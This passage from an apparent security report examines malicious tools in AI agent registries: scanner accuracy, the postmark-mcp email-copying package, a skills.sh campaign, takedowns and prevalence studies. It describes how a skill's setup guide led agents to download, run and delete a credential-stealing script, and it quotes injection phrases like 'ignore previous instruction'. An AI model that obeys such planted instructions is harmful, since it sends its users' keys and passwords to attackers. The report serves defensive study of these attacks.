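The share of listings counted as bad also depends on the definition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical-level security issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. A moderator who treated every critical issue as an attack would mostly be accusing developers who were careless rather than malicious.

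A clean result is more informative than an alarm, at least while attackers don't adapt. In the 1% example, only 3 of the 9,705 listings that pass are malicious, so a listing that passes has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. If disguises cut detection to 10%, as they did for the best scanner based on pattern rules, 90 malicious listings would pass and the chance would be about 1 in 109, hardly better than with no scan.

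### What this means for volunteer moderators

A scanner could be very useful even if most of its alarms are false. The official MCP Registry, a community project, gained about 195 servers a day in the summer of 2026. If 1% of new servers were malicious and the maintainers had a scanner as good as the one in the example, they would get about six alarms a day, two of them correct. At fifteen minutes each, checking the alarms would take an hour and a half, while reading every new server would take 49 hours.

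The scanners used on ClawHub produced far more review work than this. ClawScan flagged 25,504 skills as suspicious. At fifteen minutes each, one person would need about three years of full-time work to review them, and new skills and versions would keep arriving.

Volunteers are unlikely to examine that many alarms with equal care. A moderator who dismissed every alarm in the 1% example without reading it would be right two thirds of the time, so the habit is easy to form. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that professional engineers routinely ignore or suppress warnings from their tools. Moderators who have seen many false alarms may well miss a real one.

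Blocking every flagged listing automatically would save moderators time but leave developers to deal with the false alarms. In the 1% example, the registry would reject 198 honest listings to stop 97 malicious ones. A mistaken block may be acceptable for a new tool if its developer can learn what went wrong and resubmit it, but it is harder to justify for a tool that thousands of people already use. Detailed explanations would help honest developers fix their tools but also help attackers get past the scanner.

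A better approach might be to use a slower scanner to sort the alarms from a faster one. Running the 25,504 suspicious skills through a sandbox at two and a half minutes each would take about 1,060 computing hours, or less than five days on ten machines. Moderators could then start with the skills that tried to send out sensitive data during the test. This would still miss harmful instructions that the agent skipped, so moderators would also need to check the publisher's history and follow up on user reports.

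## What happens after a tool is listed: updates, removals and copies

A scan or review covers a tool only as it was when checked. Unless users are kept on the version that passed, the author can change the tool afterwards and keep its name, download count and place in search results. Two well-documented attacks worked this way, one on users of an email server in 2025 and one on users of a skill directory in 2026. Both started from a working copy of someone else's tool.

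### Three ways a listed tool can change

Suppose Alice's weather server passes every check on Monday. On Tuesday she could change what it does on her users' machines by uploading a new version to npm, because `npx` can fetch the newest release each time the host starts.

The official MCP Registry is stricter. In Model Context Protocol's tutorial, the entry specifies one exact version of the package, and a publisher cannot edit an entry after publishing it. A host that installed the version in Monday's entry would keep getting Monday's code. But Alice can publish a second entry within minutes, nobody reviews its behaviour, and a host that requests the latest version will receive it.

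If Alice runs the server on her own machines, as the publishers of about half of the registry's servers do, she can change the tool by deploying new code there, without changing her registry entry. Outsiders have no old and new packages to compare, so a harmful change would be hard to prove later.

The last route is for a skill to send an agent or its user to a web page that the attacker controls and can rewrite at any time, as AIR did in its test. Criminals had used outside pages in ClawHub skills a few months earlier. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that told users to install "OpenClawCLI" from a polished website. The malware was on the website, so the VirusTotal scan that ClawHub had just introduced found nothing in the skill files. A member of OpenSourceMalware's community also found a second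 lookalike site whose downloads were still harmless. A scanner that followed a link to that site would have correctly passed it that day, but the result would no longer have been valid once the owner replaced the files.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. On 15 September 2025, an npm user called phanpak uploaded postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package copied a library of the same name that Postmark kept on GitHub. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so anyone could take the name there.

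Every version of postmark-mcp up to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found no other notable difference.

The model could not have detected the extra recipient. In the code that Snyk published, the `sendEmail` tool takes a recipient, a subject and a text, and the function behind it adds the extra recipient. After each email, the tool reports success and lists only the intended recipient. A daily comparison of tool definitions, like the one OpenAI runs on its plugins, would also have missed the extra recipient, because the definition had not changed.

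Snyk dates version 1.0.0 of the package to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the 15 clean versions came out over about two days. That doesn't fit the account from Koi, which discovered the attack and says the package slowly earned trust through those versions and became part of developers' daily work. A long version history is therefore easy to fake. The publisher's record would have been little help either, since phanpak maintained 31 other packages and Koi describes him as an engineer with a profile full of legitimate projects.

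Koi's estimate of the damage has similar problems. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. But The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week, and the package was on npm for only about ten days. The estimate also counts every active download as a separate organisation, although one developer can download a package repeatedly and automated systems fetch new npm releases to copy or scan them. The real number of victims is unknown and could be far below 300.

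When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he deleted the package without replying. By 25 September, eight days after the malicious version appeared, it was gone from npm. A public database of malicious packages listed it the next day, in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Neither step affected existing installations, which kept sending blind copies of emails until users removed the package.

### The skills.sh campaign

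In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a longer attack on skills.sh, Vercel's skill directory. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, found it while looking for malicious skills to discuss at a conference. The attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | An account called karli-paperclip registers a lookalike domain and copies Paperclip's entire source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
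| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, whose files are still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the copied project |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places, and the skills become dangerous |
| 13 July | A fake Browser Use package appears on PyPI, and researchers spot it in under two hours |
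| 20 July | A fake Paperclip package appears on PyPI, and researchers spot it within the hour |
| 30 July | The attacker makes the malware run automatically when someone installs the copied project |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

From 11 July, an agent could go from an innocent request to the theft of its user's passwords in a few steps:

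1. The user asks the agent for help with Paperclip, and the agent reads a skill that describes ordinary tasks.
2. If Paperclip isn't running, the skill tells the agent to open a second file, the setup guide.
3. The guide tells the agent to download a script from the attacker's server, run it and delete it.
4. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script looks in 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.
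5. It sends what it finds to the attacker.

The guide also claimed that the attacker's copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine npm package. Some of the skills didn't refer to the guide directly but sent the agent to another skill that did. A careful user who read only the main file of the skill they were installing would have found nothing wrong.

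The attacker used two of the routes of change at once. The skills stayed listed while the files behind the listing changed, and the script came from a server where the attacker could replace it at any time. Unlike in the postmark-mcp attack, the change may have mattered more for new users than for existing ones. Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July received clean instructions and would have kept them until they updated the skill, but their install still raised the count that later users saw. On 11 July, the leading skill was eighth on the site's daily trending list.

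The same person attacked PyPI and skills.sh with much the same credential-stealing code. Researchers caught the PyPI packages within hours, while the skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. One likely reason is that more automated systems scan PyPI for malicious code than check the secondary files of skills. Both PyPI projects continued to record downloads after that, until 26 July, and Zenity Labs does not explain who or what was still downloading them.

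More attacks of this kind may follow. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later use.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, the skills.sh counters for the fake Paperclip skills totaled more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity warns that this is not a count of people and says it does not know how many victims there were.

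Much of the total probably comes from counting the same installation several times. The skills were in one repository and referred to one another, so users had reason to install several together. Zenity saw counters near 300,000 on individual skills. If everyone had installed a set of six, 1.7 million installs would mean about 283,000 installations of the set. Reinstalling the set would add to the count again, as would each job on an automated build system that set up a fresh machine every time.

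The attacker may also have inflated the counters. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker copied the project. That is a lot for an unknown copy, though Zenity doesn't accuse the attacker of faking installs.

Even a genuine install did not necessarily lead to theft. The skill files were clean until 11 July. After that, theft could happen only if the agent opened the setup guide and followed it, which it might never do for someone who already had Paperclip running. Zenity therefore advises people to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran, and otherwise to investigate.

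In Zenity's own tests, the attacker's server delivered the credential-stealing script, so some users very likely lost credentials. The counters also don't include people who got the skills from a copy elsewhere. Even one victim can matter a great deal, because a company's build machine may hold the keys to all its cloud accounts.

### A takedown in the official MCP Registry

Vercel and GitHub could remove the fake Paperclip skills directly because they controlled the listings and the repositories. The official MCP Registry stores only metadata, so a takedown there involves more organisations. Suppose Mallory has listed a copy of a bank's server that steals passwords, and a user notices:

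1. The user reports the package to npm and opens an issue on the registry's GitHub page with a title that starts "Abuse report:".
2. A maintainer with an administrator account agrees that the server is malware and changes the status of its entry to "deleted".
3. The registry leaves the entry out of its ordinary list but still provides the metadata to anyone who asks for it. Model Context Protocol says the maintainers may erase metadata in extreme cases, for example if the text itself is unlawful.
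4. Other catalogues learn of the change when they next copy the registry's data, and decide what to do about it.
5. npm decides separately whether to remove the package.

The fourth step is the weakest. The MCP Registry recommends that other catalogues keep each server's status up to date, but says only that they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. Whether a catalogue is told about a deletion also depends on how it copies the data. According to *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (2026), a description of a change to the registry's code, a catalogue that requests everything updated since its last visit receives deleted entries marked as such. One that downloads the ordinary list gets a list without Mallory's server, and if its software only adds and updates entries, it will keep the server indefinitely.

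An engineer who works on Microsoft's NuGet package store raised this problem in a GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. He worried that a catalogue that was slow to update could keep a dangerous server available after the registry had acted, and asked whether there would be a public log of deletions. A respondent said that npm, PyPI and similar stores were responsible for removing the code, because the registry hosted none. The respondent conceded that the registry probably needed a central way to handle takedowns too, but noted that the project had no long-term staff to run one.

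A catalogue that copies the data hourly and drops deleted servers would remove Mallory's entry within about an hour of the maintainers' decision. By comparison, postmark-mcp was malicious for eight days before it disappeared, and the fake Paperclip skills for 22. Most of the exposure through such a catalogue therefore comes before anyone notices the attack. A catalogue that keeps deleted servers could list Mallory's entry indefinitely.

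### Whether publishers can delete their own entries

According to the Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ, publishers cannot currently delete a server, but the code suggests they can. A change committed on 28 February 2026 added a command, `mcp-publisher status`, that lets anyone with permission to publish a server mark it as active, deprecated or deleted.

The most likely explanation is that the FAQ is out of date. A July copy of the MCP Registry's FAQ still gave the old answer, and the April version of the registry's tutorial did not list the new command. But in April, a contributor reviewing a change proposed by stationeros (2026) assumed that users could mark their servers as deleted. So publishers can probably hide an entry, although the code doesn't prove that the public registry had enabled the feature. They can't erase an entry, because it remains readable after it is marked as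 deleted.

The "deleted" status used to be a fairly clear sign that the maintainers had found spam, malware or illegal content. Now it can also mean that a developer has renamed a product or stopped maintaining it. Publishers can explain the status in a message of up to 500 characters, but a catalogue's software can't rely on free text to tell malware from a retired project.

The change also allows a "deleted" server to become "active" again, and its description mentions no exception for servers the maintainers took down. If the code contains none, Mallory could restore her own listing, and the maintainers would need another way to block her. When the MCP Registry launched, its maintainers said they could put entries on a denylist.

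### Where copies survive

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, so a takedown there should be simpler. But OpenClaw also backs them up to a public GitHub repository. In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware reported that the team left skills in this backup after removing them from ClawHub, even though OpenSourceMalware had raised the problem several times. Many people were cloning the whole repository for their own use, so they received the malicious skills too.

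Antiy used the backup to count the skills from the ClawHavoc attack that ClawHub had already taken down. But OpenClaw could have moved the malicious files to a separate archive for researchers, with a clear warning, that agents couldn't install from.

Attackers also upload copies of their own tools under new names, so blocking one name does little to stop them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's command-line program. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but a variant called clawdhub1 was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

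The most important copies are on users' machines, which registries and package stores usually cannot control. Users of postmark-mcp had to find out about the attack, uninstall the package and search their email logs for the blind copies. They also had to change any passwords or keys sent by email, because removing a tool does not recover data already stolen.

### Pinned versions

A user can pin a tool by telling the host to run one exact version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have been safe from the later change. The equivalent for skills is to keep a copy of the files from a particular day. A copy of the Paperclip skills from 5 July would not have contained the malicious guide.

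Users who pin a tool to one version don't automatically get security fixes, so somebody has to decide when to upgrade. Pinning also leaves some code free to change. The postmark-mcp package relied on five other packages and accepted newer releases of each, so a fresh installation of the pinned version could still bring in changed code. Pinning can't freeze a remote server or a web page.

A compromise is to upgrade automatically, but only to versions that have been public for some time. A one-day delay would have given researchers enough time to spot both fake PyPI packages. Catching postmark-mcp would have taken a delay of more than a week, since Koi exposed it on the eighth day, and catching the Paperclip skills would have taken more than three weeks. A delay also keeps users exposed to flaws that the new version fixes, and it works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime.

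### Signed releases

If users' software accepted only releases signed with the developer's key, it would reject releases from someone who had stolen the developer's npm password but not the key. Signing would not have stopped phanpak or karli-paperclip, who could have signed their own malicious releases.

Some package stores also record which GitHub project a release came from, but this doesn't prove that the release was built from the project's public code. The fake Paperclip package on PyPI had harmless public source code, but its automated release job ignored that code and sent PyPI a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The record would have been accurate, and a user who followed it would have been reassured by source code that didn't match the package. Docker avoids this problem when it builds an image from source and signs it itself, but then Docker has to run the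 build system and protect the signing key.

### Checking changes again

If a catalogue keeps its own copy of each approved version and checks every change before users receive it, the author can't swap the files behind a listing. Anthropic does this for plugins. Under such a rule, the attacker on skills.sh would have had to submit the 11 July setup guide as an update. A scanner that read the whole folder would have had a good chance of noticing a command to download and run a hidden script.

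Changes can be easier to judge than whole programs. A reviewer comparing postmark-mcp 1.0.15 with 1.0.16 would have had one suspicious line to read. But by Kraishan's count, the official registry holds more than three times as many versions as servers, and each version would need its own review. Urgent fixes would wait in the same queue unless the catalogue let trusted publishers skip it, which would make their accounts more attractive to thieves. A catalogue also can't compare versions of a remote server's code if it has never seen that code.

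### Disabling a tool remotely

Each time it starts, a host could check its tools against a list of known malware and refuse to run any that appear on it. This kind of remote disabling is the only one of these remedies that reaches copies already on users' machines. It would have stopped postmark-mcp for everyone whose host used the list, including people who never read about the attack.

The owner of the list would have a lot of power. A mistaken entry could halt a company's work, and if the host sent the owner the names of its tools to check, the owner would learn what each user had installed. The host could avoid this disclosure by downloading the whole list and checking it on the user's machine. The registry's own "deleted" status would be a poor basis for such a system if publishers can set it, because someone who stole a popular developer's account could switch off that developer's tools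 for all their users.

Attacks that depend on an outside website can already be partly disabled remotely by taking the site down. OpenSourceMalware worked with Vercel to take the "OpenClawCLI" site offline by 9 February. This broke the link in every copy of the 40 skills, including those that remained in ClawHub's GitHub backup. The takedown did not help people who had already installed the malware.

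## How much malicious material the registries contain

Attacks such as ClawHavoc and postmark-mcp prove that malicious tools get into registries, but they don't show how common such tools are. Estimates range from 0.06% of the servers in four MCP directories to 12% of the skills on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc attack. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Two studies of large skill collections in early 2026 checked cases by hand and found about one malicious skill in 630 and one in 375, though the true share was probably somewhat higher.

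### What each study counted

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, searched tool descriptions from mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP in the summer of 2025. They used a program to find phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and labels such as "important", which attract a model's attention. It found suspicious wording in 18 of about 31,000 servers. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including one named damn-vulnerable-MCP-server. Another five seem to have been legitimate servers whose developers told the model to call a second tool, for example to clear an email from the inbox after dealing with it. None of the 18 was a clear case of a real attack.

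The search was unlikely to find a careful attacker. It would have missed a harmful instruction written in ordinary language, and it didn't cover malicious code, such as the line in postmark-mcp that copied emails.

Researchers have studied skills more closely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used pattern rules and language models to scan 31,132 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp in December 2025. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, examined 98,380 skills collected from the same marketplaces a month later. The team ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys. Both marketplaces build their catalogues mainly by crawling public GitHub repositories, so someone may be able to get a skill listed without submitting it.

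*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, 2026) examined skills that ClawHub had hosted at any time up to 3 February 2026. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 150,108 skills from seven registries after removing duplicates, the most of any study in the table below. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub in summer 2026.

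The table puts these results beside Koi's count and the ClawScan verdicts from Koc and colleagues.

| Study and date of data | Registry and sample | What counted as malicious | How the researchers confirmed it | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao, June–July 2025 | Four MCP directories; about 31,000 servers | Suspicious wording in a tool description | Read by hand; most were demonstrations | 18 | 0.06% |
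| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | skills.rest and skillsmp; 31,132 skills | At least one high-severity pattern | Mostly unconfirmed | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp; 98,380 skills | Harmful behaviour that looked intentional | Test runs, then two human reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | ClawHub; all 2,857 skills | Malware, or instructions to install it | Koi's own analysis | 341 | 11.9% |
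| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February 2026 | ClawHub; 3,984 past and present skills | A malicious payload | Human review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, about March 2026 | Seven registries; 150,108 skills | Operations that together form an attack | Human review of flagged skills | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | ClawHub; 67,453 skills | A "malicious" verdict from ClawScan | Unconfirmed | 206 | 0.31% |
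| Pandey and colleagues, July–August 2026 | skillsmp and ClawHub; 6,309 skills | A threat score of at least 0.5 out of 1 | Human review unfinished | 338 | 5.4% |

The last row combines 206 skills that scored high enough for a "malicious" label with 132 "suspicious" ones. ClawScan also labelled 206 skills malicious, but the match is a coincidence. "Suspicious" also has no common meaning, since it covered 2.1% of the skills in the summer study and 37.8% of those that ClawScan judged.

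### One collection, two rates

The January study published its numbers for each stage of the work, so it is possible to calculate the rate for the same skills under two definitions:

1. Pattern rules and a language model searched 98,380 skills and flagged 4,287, or 4.4%.
2. The researchers ran all 4,287 in containers, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as connecting to an address that their documentation didn't mention.
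3. Two reviewers examined all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. That is 0.16% of the original collection.

The rate of malicious skills is 27 times as high if every skill that a scanner flagged is counted as it is if only those that people saw misbehave in a way they judged deliberate are counted. Most of the 605 skills that reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools for sensitive tasks, such as managing passwords or testing a company's defences.

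The lower figure is a minimum. The reviewers also read 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that the tests had not confirmed, and about eight were attacks. If the same share held for all 4,130, the tests missed about 78 attacks, which would raise the rate to 0.24%. But 93% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", the study's term for code that did not activate within 60 seconds. The researchers neither counted these skills as malicious nor cleared them. If all of them were attacks, the rate would be about 4.2%, but that is unlikely because many of the unconfirmed skills are legitimate tools. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan.

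Mixing the two definitions can make malicious material appear to be increasing when it may not be. In January the confirmed rate on skillsmp was 0.19%. In the summer Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in 6.6% of their skillsmp sample, which looks like a 35-fold rise in seven months. But the January scan had flagged 4.7% of skillsmp before any testing. Comparing the flagged rates gives a rise of about 40%, which differences between the scanners and the samples could explain.

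### Listings, authors and clean-ups

A single publisher can dominate a count of malicious skills. One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills in the January study by adapting a template to 85 different brands. Each copy included an assurance that it never transmitted users' credentials, along with instructions to download and run a script from the attacker's server. Those 85 skills appear to have been on skillsmp, where the share of skills confirmed as malicious was 0.19%, compared with 0.08% on skills.rest. Without them, the share on skillsmp would fall to 0.07%.

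Other collections are just as concentrated in a few campaigns. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from real registries, of which 81% came from two accounts and 86% used the fake-prerequisite trick seen in ClawHavoc. A scanner that recognises a couple of campaigns can therefore find most of the known malicious skills, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones.

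Counting malicious publishers instead of malicious listings gives a smaller number but not necessarily a lower rate. The January study's 157 malicious skills came from at most 73 publishers, but the whole collection came from only 11,246 GitHub repositories. If each malicious publisher used one repository, 0.65% of repositories would have contained malicious skills, four times the rate for skills. A moderator deciding which accounts to ban would want the number of malicious publishers, while a user choosing from a search page would care more about the share of malicious listings.

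The date of a scan affects the measured rate most on ClawHub. Koi's rate of nearly 12% dates from the height of the attack, and ClawScan's rate four months later was 0.3%. The fall is partly due to takedowns and partly due to the registry's growth. ClawHub had 67,453 skills by then, so even if all 341 malicious skills Koi counted had still been there, they would have made up only 0.5% of the total.

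The Snyk researchers examined ClawHub two days after Koi did and included skills that ClawHub had already deleted, yet they confirmed only 76 as malicious. They hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged. If they had counted every skill with a critical alert, the malicious share would have been 13.4% instead of 1.9%. They also counted copies of a malicious skill separately if they appeared under different names or accounts, and one attacker had published over 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out on 5 February.

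Most other studies can count only what is still online when researchers collect the data. Liu and colleagues left out 7,353 skills in December, 17% of their first crawl, because the repositories had disappeared. *Context Matters* (2026) assembled 238,180 unique skills and found another 21,800 that marketplaces still listed after their files were gone. Some of the missing skills may have been malicious ones that GitHub or their authors had removed, and others may only have moved.

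### How the methods compare

The studies of MCP servers and skills used very different methods, which may partly explain why servers seem safer in the table. In the January study, 84% of the harmful features were in SKILL.md, where a scanner can read them. A malicious server can keep its harmful part in code, or on a remote machine that researchers cannot inspect, so a search of tool descriptions will find less. Studies of descriptions also disagree. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers, about 95 times the share in which Li and Gao found suspicious wording.

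Reading a skill's files and running the skill also produce different results. Pandey and colleagues did both for all but three of their listings. A model reading the files flagged a threat in 303 skills, while a model judging the test runs flagged one in 44. Only 11 skills were in both groups. A single run uses few of a skill's features, and reading the files can't establish what the agent would do with the instructions. The January study would have missed any attack that only a test run could reveal, since it ran only skills whose files had already looked suspicious.

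The summer study's verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict, and most changes involved skills close to a threshold. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen skills rated benign in full and found no missed threat. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 2%, which would mean some 125 more malicious skills in the collection. There is no comparable figure for false alarms among the 338 flagged skills. Pandey and two of the other authors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

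The confirmed counts deserve more trust, although outsiders have checked them only lightly. Wang and colleagues flagged 620 skills and judged 400 of them malicious, a much higher proportion than in the January study. The registries had not yet responded when they wrote their paper. The registries removed or delisted all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported in January, but this supports the findings only weakly, because an operator loses little by removing an obscure skill on request.

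Researchers also differ on whether malice requires deception. Roughly a third of the skills with a threat signal in the summer study were hacking tools, many of which can also be used for legitimate security testing. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 5.4% to about 3.6%. A study of OpenAI's GPT Store, cited by Liu and colleagues in their January paper, counted rule violations and found them in 2,051 of 755,297 GPTs, or 0.27%. That rate is almost identical to the one in *MALSKILLS*, but the two measure different things, since the GPT Store violations included producing harmful content as well as leaking private data.

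### Vulnerable tools and malicious ones

A malicious tool is meant to harm the user, while a vulnerable tool has a flaw that somebody else could exploit, whatever its developer intended. Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers in the four MCP directories, 46 times the number with suspicious descriptions. One of them draws charts by running text from the model as code. Its developer probably meant no harm, but an attacker who influenced the model's request could run a program on the user's machine. When Li and Gao checked 41 of the vulnerable servers by hand, 37 had a real flaw.

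A listing can be vulnerable even if its tool is sound. Li and Gao also found 516 cases in which a directory listing relied on a GitHub account name that its owner had given up, so anyone could register it. An attacker could claim the name, recreate the project and take over the listing without submitting anything to the directory.

A tool can also be powerful without being malicious or flawed. In the summer study, seven in ten skills could do something sensitive, and half could run commands on the user's machine. About 10% combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A legitimate email assistant needs all three. The researchers judged 1,306 skills benign even though an attacker could do a lot with them. That is nearly four times the number they flagged as threats.

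Some tools are hard to classify as malicious or harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that downloaded new instructions from Moltbook's website every few hours. They warn that Moltbook's operator could have used the skill to hijack 1.5 million users, though they don't accuse Moltbook of an attack.

Headlines often merge these properties. The best-known figure from the December study is that 26.1% of skills were vulnerable, a term Liu and colleagues used for deliberate malware, careless code and anything else that could be dangerous. About half of the 8,126 skills they flagged had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying which version of another package to use. They describe the high-severity group, 5.2% of all skills, as likely malicious. But when they read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear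 signs of malice in only 23. Fetching a script from the internet puts a skill in the high-severity group, though many legitimate installers do that.

Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat 26.1% as a count of malicious skills, but people who cite a number tend to leave out such warnings. Pandey and colleagues describe the 5.2% as skills that showed likely malicious intent. They note that this figure is close to their own 5.4% and call the match weak evidence that their rate is right. The match is even weaker evidence than they suggest, because both figures consist mostly of unconfirmed flags.

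Wang and colleagues write that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, about 19 times the 76 that Snyk confirmed. In Snyk's report, 1,467 is the number of skills with a non-critical security issue, or possibly with any security issue, since the wording is unclear. Koc and colleagues describe their own data more carefully. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of ClawHub, and they call its findings "advisory risk signals, not accusations".

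### Whether popularity or marketplace controls help

Stars and downloads are at best a weak guide to whether a skill is malicious. In the summer study, the share of ClawHub skills with a threat signal fell from 4.6% in the least-downloaded group to 2.0% in the most-downloaded. On skillsmp, which shows stars instead of downloads, there was no clear trend: the rates were 5.8%, 7.4% and 6.6% from the least to the most popular group. The study excluded the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used, so these results cover only the middle of each marketplace.

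Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and got no critical alerts, while their scanner's test for suspicious downloads alone flagged 10.9% of skills on ClawHub. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may reflect differences between the sites rather than popularity. The sample was also too small to show whether confirmed malware was rarer among the top skills. If 1.9% of them were malicious, as on ClawHub, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 15% of the time. The researchers advise against relying on popularity, and the fake Paperclip skills later trended on skills.sh.

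Popular skills tend to be more powerful. The share that Pandey and colleagues considered risky rose with popularity on both marketplaces, from 62% to 70% on ClawHub and from 36% to 43% on skillsmp. A popular skill that turned malicious could therefore often do more damage than an obscure one.

Skills from popular repositories may be slightly less likely to have vulnerabilities. In the December study, skills from repositories with more than 100 stars had a vulnerability rate of 35%, compared with 46% for the rest. Recent maintenance made no detectable difference to the rate.

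It is even harder to tell whether a marketplace's controls work. In the summer study, 6.6% of skills on skillsmp and 3.6% on ClawHub showed signs of a threat. According to skillsmp's documentation, it scans skills when users install them, which might protect those users but wouldn't keep a malicious skill out of the catalogue. The comparison is also fragile, and Pandey and colleagues decline to rank the marketplaces. When they had covered only 862 ClawHub skills, the rate there was 6.3%, and it fell after they added 1,500 more.

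Li and Gao found vulnerabilities in 1.2% of servers from the MCP directory MCP Store and 4.4% of those from another, mcp.so. They suggest that MCP Store may vet its entries better, but their other results don't support this. MCP Store had half of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions and the highest shares of empty projects and missing READMEs.

A better test would apply one definition of "malicious" to the same marketplace before and after it changed its rules. ClawHub's decision to hold new versions until they pass a scan allows such a comparison, but none of the studies in the table makes one.

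### What the counts leave out

None of the studies in the table covers the official MCP Registry, and Li and Gao collected their data before it opened. The skill studies also leave out private company catalogues and skills that people send each other directly. In a later crawl, Liu and colleagues found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January, so their earlier confirmed rate describes only a small part of what was available later in the year.

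The most important gap is harm per install. A rate tells users how likely they are to meet a malicious skill if they pick one at random, but nobody chooses skills that way. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 20 are malicious, a rate of 0.2%. The chance that a given install is malicious depends on which skills people choose:

- If all skills are equally popular, one install in 500 is malicious.
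- If malicious skills get a tenth as many installs as the others, it is about one in 5,000.
- If one malicious skill gets as many installs as 500 ordinary skills, and the rest are equally popular, it is about one in 20.

An install leads to harm only if the agent follows the malicious instructions, or runs the code, on a machine with something worth stealing. The studies provide only limited evidence of how often that happens. Liu and colleagues describe a backup skill with 2,847 downloads that collected keys and passwords, but they don't report how many users lost any. When Pandey and colleagues ran more than 6,300 skills once each, three runs included an attempt to send data out that the researchers classed as theft. The runs were sandboxed and mostly lasted a single session, while a real user may keep a skill for months and give it access to real accounts.

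## Who is responsible for a published tool

If a malicious tool steals someone's passwords, the victim could in principle hold its publisher responsible, but would first have to identify them. The organisations that list tools mostly disclaim responsibility in their terms, and European laws on online platforms and software security don't fit free tools well. Users and their employers therefore have to do much of the work of keeping bad tools out.

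### Who runs the official registry

A working group runs the official MCP Registry. In mid-July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* listed four active members. The two leads were Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, which has its own directory of MCP servers, and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok, which makes software for running such servers. The other two worked for TeamSpark and Ravenmail. Adam Jones of Anthropic and Toby Padilla of GitHub had emeritus status, which the project gives to members who stop taking part for three months.

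Model Context Protocol lists Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among the registry's major backers. None of the three had an active member in the group, though they may support the registry in other ways. The leads' employers could gain from favourable treatment in the registry, but the charter limits this risk because it does not let the group rank servers or choose between them for users.

The working group answers to the Model Context Protocol's core maintainers, who can overrule it by majority vote. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. Under the protocol's governance rules, people hold these posts as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Only a lead maintainer can propose changing these rules, and two thirds of the core maintainers must approve the change. An outsider who wanted an elected moderation board, for instance, would first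 have to persuade Soria Parra or Delimarsky to propose it.

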